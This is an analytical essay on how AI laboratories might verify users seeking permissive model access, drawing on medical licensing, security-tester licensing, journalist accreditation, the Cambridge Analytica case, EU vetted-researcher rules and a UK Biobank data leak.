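Figures from the advocacy group Public Citizen suggest that some state medical boards fail to discipline doctors who warrant it. From 2017 to 2019, boards took about 2.3 serious disciplinary actions a year for every 1,000 doctors in Kentucky, but only 0.3 in Washington, DC. Differences in the doctors themselves are unlikely to explain a gap that large. In 2011, the group looked at 10,672 doctors whose hospitals had restricted or revoked their right to treat patients there. State boards had taken no action against 5,887 of them, or 55%, even though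 the hospitals had already found a problem and identified the doctor responsible.

A laboratory therefore shouldn't treat a clean record as proof of good conduct. It should also expect little to come of reporting a doctor who misuses a model, unless the misuse harmed a patient or broke the law.

A licence also doesn't show what its holder intends to do. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, was convicted in 1976 of forging prescriptions to feed his own addiction, but the General Medical Council let him keep practising. A public inquiry later identified 215 patients he had killed, mostly with opioids he could obtain as a doctor. Checks on competence and identity would not have singled him out, because he was a competent doctor whose name and address were known.

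That case is extreme, but licensing has the same limits in ordinary ones. A licence is decent evidence that someone knows the work, and very good evidence of who she is and where to find her. But when Ellison asks a model about a dangerous drug combination, the register can't show whether she is treating a patient or planning to poison someone.

### Whether security researchers should need a licence

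In most countries, nobody needs a licence to test computer security. Anthropic accepts several professional certificates as evidence, and some issuers can withdraw them for misconduct, but a holder who loses one can keep working. Singapore, however, has required firms and freelancers that sell penetration testing there to hold a government licence since 2022.

Licensing would make a ban apply across companies, much like the shared exclusion lists proposed for biology. A licensing board could investigate a case once and publish the result for every laboratory and employer. Small AI companies would benefit most, since they can't afford their own investigators.

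A government licence could also fix a legal weakness in the laboratories' forms, because legislators can require licence applicants to sign under penalty of perjury. An applicant who lied to the board about his career would then commit a crime even if he never obtained anything of value from a laboratory.

The deterrent would be strongest for people like Pike. If she earns £20,000 a year more as a tester than she could elsewhere, losing her licence for ten years would cost her £200,000. A 19-year-old who passed the exam last week and could easily take another job might lose very little, and laboratories know least about applicants like him.

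Much of the harm from licensing would fall on newcomers. The economists Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared American states that license an occupation with states that don't, and estimated in 2019 that licensing reduces the number of people working in the occupation by 17 to 27%. The effect may be especially large in security, because many good researchers taught themselves as teenagers or work in countries that would have no licensing board. If 5,000 people would otherwise enter the field each year and a licence kept out 20% of them, 1,000 fewer people would start looking for flaws each year, while criminals would continue to look for them without a licence.

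Boards would also have to decide what counts as misconduct, which is much harder in security than in nursing. A software company embarrassed by a published flaw could file a complaint against the person who found it, much as Diebold used copyright notices against people who shared its leaked emails. A government could revoke the licence of a researcher who had exposed its spyware. Even a researcher who won her case might be unable to work for months.

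A compulsory licence therefore seems poor value, particularly if it centres on an exam. An exam tests competence, which laboratories have least reason to worry about, since a highly competent liar is more dangerous than a clumsy one. A voluntary register would give laboratories most of what they lack at a much lower cost. It could verify members' identities, charge a small fee, and publish complaints that an independent panel had upheld. Laboratories could accept membership as one kind of evidence for access to their most permissive tiers and leave ordinary security work open to everyone.

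The register would still need a way to admit people with no history. A new member could start in a tier where filters block the most dangerous requests. After a year of work supervised by an established member, she would have a reputation to lose and could move up.

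## Journalists and researchers who have no licence to show

A medical board can tell an AI laboratory whether someone is a doctor, but nobody keeps an official register of journalists in Britain or the United States, where anyone may report the news without permission. Academics can usually ask a university to confirm their post, but no board can strike them off. Independent researchers have neither a licence nor an employer.

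A compulsory register of journalists would give whoever ran it power over the press. Costa Rica once required journalists to belong to a professional association, and its courts convicted a reporter, Stephen Schmidt, of working without membership. In 1985, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised that compulsory licensing of this kind was incompatible with freedom of expression.

Dana Okafor, a hypothetical freelance reporter in Pittsburgh, has received leaked files from a spyware company. She wants a model to reverse-engineer the code and confirm which phones it can break into, but ordinary safeguards may block some of this work. No AI lab seems to offer an access tier for journalists. OpenAI's support for newsrooms consists of money, credits and training. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reports $5 million in funding and $3 million in credits over two years for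 the American Journalism Project, a nonprofit. *New 6-month programme from WAN-IFRA and OpenAI supports AI-native product development* (Valderrábano, 2026) describes a programme that helps 24 media organisations design news products.

Okafor could apply to Anthropic for Defense Access, which covers malware analysis and accepts individuals, but she would be admitted as a malware analyst, and being a reporter wouldn't help her application. The tiers she would need to write an exploit to prove her story, or to test a biology model, are closed to individuals.

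### A research app that became a voter database

Facebook used to let outside developers collect data from people who installed their apps and from those people's friends, even if the friends hadn't installed them. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the University of Cambridge, had such an app for his research lab. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, wanted the same sort of data to predict the personalities of American voters.

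In April 2014, Facebook announced that it would stop giving developers data about users' friends, but existing apps could continue for a year. Cambridge Analytica had no existing app. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, reports in *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018) that the company first approached the Cambridge academic David Stillwell, who refused, citing data protection. Another Cambridge academic, Kogan, then agreed.

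Phillips describes what happened next in *Opinion of the Commission*, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decision. Kogan set up a company on 29 May 2014, and six days later it signed a contract with SCL Elections, Cambridge Analytica's British affiliate, to collect Facebook data and match it to voter records. Kogan then repurposed his research app. Cambridge Analytica and SCL paid more than $500,000 in costs, including for recruiting people to take a survey through the app. About 250,000 to 270,000 Americans authorised the app, which reached 50 to 65 million of their friends. Facebook estimated that the app reached 87 million people worldwide.

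Facebook's policy let developers use the data to improve people's experience of an app, but not for commercial purposes. According to the ICO, Cambridge Analytica knew it was commercialising data that Facebook had provided "on a research basis". Kogan told a parliamentary committee in 2018 that the app's own terms had allowed him to sell the data. Facebook's chief technology officer told the same committee that the company hadn't read all of those terms.

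The people who took the survey were deceived too. Half of them initially refused to share their Facebook data, so a promise was added to the app that it would not download "your name or any other identifiable information". But it did collect their Facebook user IDs, which link directly to their profiles.

When newspapers reported the arrangement in December 2015, Facebook demanded that everyone delete the data, and Kogan and SCL Elections certified that they had. But Phillips found that other people or companies still had the data, or models built from it. The ICO also found that Cambridge Analytica had failed to delete everything promptly despite its assurances. ICO investigators recovered what appeared to be Kogan's data from several places, including personal email accounts.

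Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and didn't answer the FTC's complaint, so it never contested the agency's findings. But the British investigators, who had seized servers and interviewed former staff, reached similar conclusions about the deletion.

An identity or role check would have approved Kogan, who used his real name and was a Cambridge academic. His purpose changed later, and anyone could have established the date from the contract. Facebook could have asked app owners each year who was paying for their work. It could also have sent an auditor in 2015 instead of accepting a certificate, though an auditor can't prove that nobody kept a copy on a memory stick.

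### Who paid

| Who | Penalty | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | £500,000 | Imposed October 2018, paid November 2019 | Unfair and insecure handling of users' data |
| Facebook | $5 billion | Settled July 2019 | Deceiving users about their control over their data, in breach of a 2012 order |
| Facebook | $100 million | Settled July 2019 | Misleading investors about the risk of misuse |
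| SCL Elections | £18,000 | 2019 | Ignoring an order to give an American academic his data |
| Kogan and Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive | No fine; orders to delete the data and not mislead people about privacy | Settled July 2019 | Deceiving the app's users |
| Nix | Seven-year ban from running companies | 2020 | Misconduct as a director of SCL Elections |

The ICO (2020) reported the British fines and the ban in a closing letter to Parliament. The $100 million went to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The SEC (2019) alleged that Facebook had described misuse of data as hypothetical when it knew a researcher had already passed on the data of about 30 million users.

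Facebook paid more than $5 billion, although the largest penalty covered much more than this case. The two men who ran the project paid no fine to the FTC. The ICO had wanted to fine SCL substantially, but the company went into administration in May 2018 and its creditors would have borne the cost. No regulator seems to have punished anyone for signing a false deletion certificate.

Facebook told Kogan what he couldn't do with the data but relied on him to comply. Regulators treated that as Facebook's failure as well as his. An AI laboratory that relies on a researcher's promise should expect the same treatment if its own checks turn out to be poor, at least where a regulator has the power to act.

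### Vetted researchers in the European Union

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, lets researchers apply for non-public data from the largest platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health. A national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, rather than the platform, decides whether they qualify.

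| Condition | What the researcher provides | How well anyone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation with a research organisation | Evidence of the affiliation | Easily, by asking the organisation |
| Independence from commercial interests | A statement about those interests | Partly, since side contracts can stay hidden |
| Disclosed funding | Details of who pays for the research | Partly, through grant records |
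| Ability to keep the data secure and confidential | A description of the safeguards | By inspection |
| Data and time limits that are necessary and proportionate | An explanation of why the project needs them | By expert review |
| Research into systemic risks in the EU, or how platforms reduce them | A research plan | Partly, by comparing it with later work |
| Free publication of the results | A commitment to publish | Only afterwards |

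A researcher can apply through the coordinator in her own country, which makes an initial assessment, or directly to the coordinator where the platform is established. The latter is often Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because many large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland. The regulator expects many applications, so its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages researchers to apply through their home coordinator, but it makes the final assessment for platforms based in Ireland.

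The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, which it can do if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would create a serious security risk or expose trade secrets. The coordinator rules on the objection, so a platform can't reject a researcher merely because her last study embarrassed it. The researcher may then get the data through an API or inside a secure processing environment, where she can analyse it under supervision without taking away a full copy.

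Access ends if the coordinator investigates and finds that the researcher no longer meets the conditions, but the researcher has the right to respond first. AI laboratories' contracts generally give users much less protection. OpenAI, for example, can suspend a customer at its sole discretion.

Kogan would have had more trouble under these rules. His university post would have met the first condition, but he would have had to hide his contract with SCL, the political consultancy that was paying for the whole project. A secure environment would also have made it harder to hand the data to SCL.

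The system has been slow to start. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, and nearly seven months later the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) described a meeting with platforms to help launch the first requests. A doctoral student might be able to wait that long, but a reporter covering next month's election can't. It is also too early to know how often vetted researchers break the rules.

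Okafor couldn't become a vetted researcher on her own because she doesn't belong to a research organisation. A lighter route covers data that is already public. *Researchers' access to data*, from Romania's coordinator, ANCOM, explains that this route is open to researchers at nonprofits. They don't need to belong to a research organisation, but they must still meet the conditions on independence, funding, security and necessity. A journalist studying systemic risks at a nonprofit newsroom might qualify. Platforms handle these requests themselves, and some have resisted. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

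### Approved projects and borrowed logins at UK Biobank

UK Biobank, a charity, holds health data from 500,000 volunteers and shares it with approved researchers after removing names and addresses. The researchers' institutions sign an agreement not to pass the data on. In April 2026, an anonymous researcher warned the charity that somebody was advertising its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba.

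UK Biobank (2026) found three listings that offered the data and traced all three to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In one case, a postgraduate who wasn't on the project had used a colleague's login, and in another, a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. The third remained unexplained. The charity believes that nobody bought the data, but it relied heavily on what the hospitals told it and couldn't verify this independently.

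This looks much like the leak of Claude Mythos Preview, in which forum members used a contractor's credentials. The charity had vetted the projects and registered researchers, but not the people who took the data. It could punish the hospitals, because they had signed an agreement that made them responsible for what happened through their accounts.

The charity banned the institutions it considered responsible, and Alibaba removed the listings. The ICO began looking into whether a third party had committed a criminal offence. UK Biobank also closed its research platform to everyone, at the government's request, and emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them. Much of the disruption therefore fell on the honest majority, some of whom complained that they would miss thesis deadlines or funding milestones.

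Since 2024, the charity had required most new projects to use its secure platform. But researchers could still download their results, and no software checked whether a file labelled as results contained individual patients' records. The people behind the listings apparently altered the data before exporting it. Checking every file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so the charity planned an automated system for early 2027, with some manual checks before then.

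Older copies are a bigger problem. About 1,500 institutions had downloaded data before the rules changed, and around 700 had not confirmed that they deleted it when their projects ended. Many may simply have ignored an email. UK Biobank now intends to collect confirmations and audit some of the institutions, which its agreement allows. *UK Biobank seeks to recall downloads after health data breach* (Moran, 2026) describes this as an attempt to recall the data.

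The audits needn't cover every institution. If 35 of the 700 institutions still had the data, visiting 60 at random would give the charity about a 96% chance of choosing at least one of them. The charity might still miss a hidden copy, as Facebook's auditors might have. But an institution that expects a visit has a reason to search its own servers first.

### Deciding who is a journalist

Some countries leave the recognition of journalists to the profession. In the US Congress, committees of correspondents elected by their colleagues decide who gets a press pass. Their rules exclude lobbyists and favour people who earn their living from reporting. In France, a commission of employers' and journalists' representatives issues press cards, mainly to people who get most of their income from journalism.

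Peers can usually recognise real reporting, and they are less likely than a minister to reject someone for criticising the government. But they may be suspicious of newcomers and competitors. In the 1970s, a committee of journalists that handled press passes for Congress refused them to *Consumer Reports* because a consumer advocacy group published it. The magazine sued and won at first, but an appeals court held that courts couldn't interfere with Congress's arrangements. In 2014, another committee of journalists turned down SCOTUSblog, a respected site about the Supreme Court, whose publisher was also a practising lawyer. Okafor might fail a test based on income from journalism if she pays her rent by teaching.

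A letter from an editor is quicker, and a lab can check it by calling the newsroom on a number it found independently. This works well for a staff reporter at an established paper. But a freelancer may have no editor until she has finished the investigation, and anyone can set up a news website and write their own letter. An editor who wants the story also has a reason to vouch for the freelancer, much as a small security firm has a reason to confirm its own tester's job.

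Courts in several countries look at what a person does instead of who employs them. In *von Bulow v. von Bulow* (1987), a US appeals court held that someone claiming a reporter's right to protect sources must have begun gathering the information with the intent to inform the public. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California court protected the operators of websites that had published leaks about an unreleased Apple product. It declined to decide whether their work was "legitimate" journalism.

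This is the fairest test for people like Okafor, but it's hard to apply to an access form. A judge usually looks back at what someone gathered and published, with lawyers on both sides. A laboratory has to decide before the story exists, and her claim that she intends to publish is another statement of purpose it can't verify. The laboratory can at least look at what she has published before.

### The Pentagon's pledge

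A government can attach conditions to a press pass even after it has recognised the holder as a journalist. In the autumn of 2025, the US Defense Department told reporters who worked in the Pentagon to sign an acknowledgement of new rules or give up their passes. The rules appeared to let officials treat a reporter as a security risk for soliciting information that staff weren't authorised to disclose, including some unclassified information.

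The department pointed out that reporters only had to confirm that they understood the rules, not that they agreed with them. But asking officials for information they haven't been told to release is a large part of a defence reporter's job. A reporter who signed would have given the department a document it could use against her. Nearly every major news organisation refused, including Fox News, and dozens of reporters handed in their passes that October.

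The *New York Times* sued in December. In March 2026, a federal judge, Paul Friedman, ruled that central parts of the policy were unconstitutional because it discriminated against reporters based on viewpoint and was too vague for them to know which ordinary reporting could cost them their passes. He ordered the department to restore the *Times* reporters' passes. The department said it would appeal, and within days it announced new rules that required escorts inside the building, so the ruling did not fully restore the access reporters had before.

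An AI laboratory is a private company, so the US Constitution wouldn't stop it from imposing a similar pledge. It also has a conflict of interest, because reporters write about AI laboratories. A promise to use a model only for "responsible journalism" would let the company cut off a reporter whose article it disliked. A promise such as "I will not use this model to enter a computer without its owner's permission" is much safer, because it restricts what she does with the tool, not what she asks people or publishes. Specific promises of this kind also worked best in the experiments on honesty oaths.

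### Options for people without an institution

References are the easiest substitute for an employer. Okafor could name two people who know her work, such as a former editor and a digital security trainer, and the laboratory could ask them what she has published and whether they know about this project. A laboratory could give referees something to lose, as vouching institutions have, by refusing further references from anyone who vouched for a user it later banned for deliberate misuse. But if it punished referees for honest mistakes, few people would vouch for a stranger, and those without contacts would be shut out.

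A reporter could also link to years of published articles, as Sebastian van de Meer did with his blog. AI can now fill a fake website with plausible articles in a day, so a reviewer should look for dated copies in a web archive or corrections by other newspapers. Published articles are little help to a student with her first big story, or to someone in an authoritarian country who has to publish under a pseudonym. A press-freedom group that knows who the pseudonymous reporter is could confirm her identity to the laboratory without disclosing it, but the laboratory would then have to trust the group.

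A supervised environment relies less on the applicant's history. The laboratory could let her examine the spyware on its own servers and check what she takes out. UK Biobank's experience suggests that this check is essential and expensive. Supervision also poses a particular risk to journalists, because whoever supervises the work may see confidential material. Okafor's files might identify the employee who leaked them, and a court could order the laboratory to hand over its records.

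An independent organisation would be a better host. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, already analyses spyware found on journalists' phones. If a group like this had access to the model, Okafor could give the group the files and get a report back. She wouldn't need to attest to anything about the model, and the AI company wouldn't need to know who she is. But the group would have to agree to take her case, and a small team could easily have a queue of several months.

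When someone does need direct access, a laboratory can make it narrow and temporary. Okafor might get two weeks to analyse the files she described, with the model still refusing to write new attack code. Suppose, using invented figures, that a dishonest user would do $1 million of damage with a year of broad access but only $20,000 with two weeks of narrow access. The expected damage per user would then be $1,000 if one in 1,000 users with broad access were dishonest, or one in 20 with narrow access. The laboratory could therefore accept much weaker evidence of honesty when granting narrow access.

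Two weeks of access may be too short for a year-long investigation, so a journalist would need a quick way to renew it. The laboratory should ask whether she kept to the agreed use, not whether she has published anything or what the article said. If it refuses to renew, someone outside the laboratory should be able to review the decision, especially when her story is about the laboratory.
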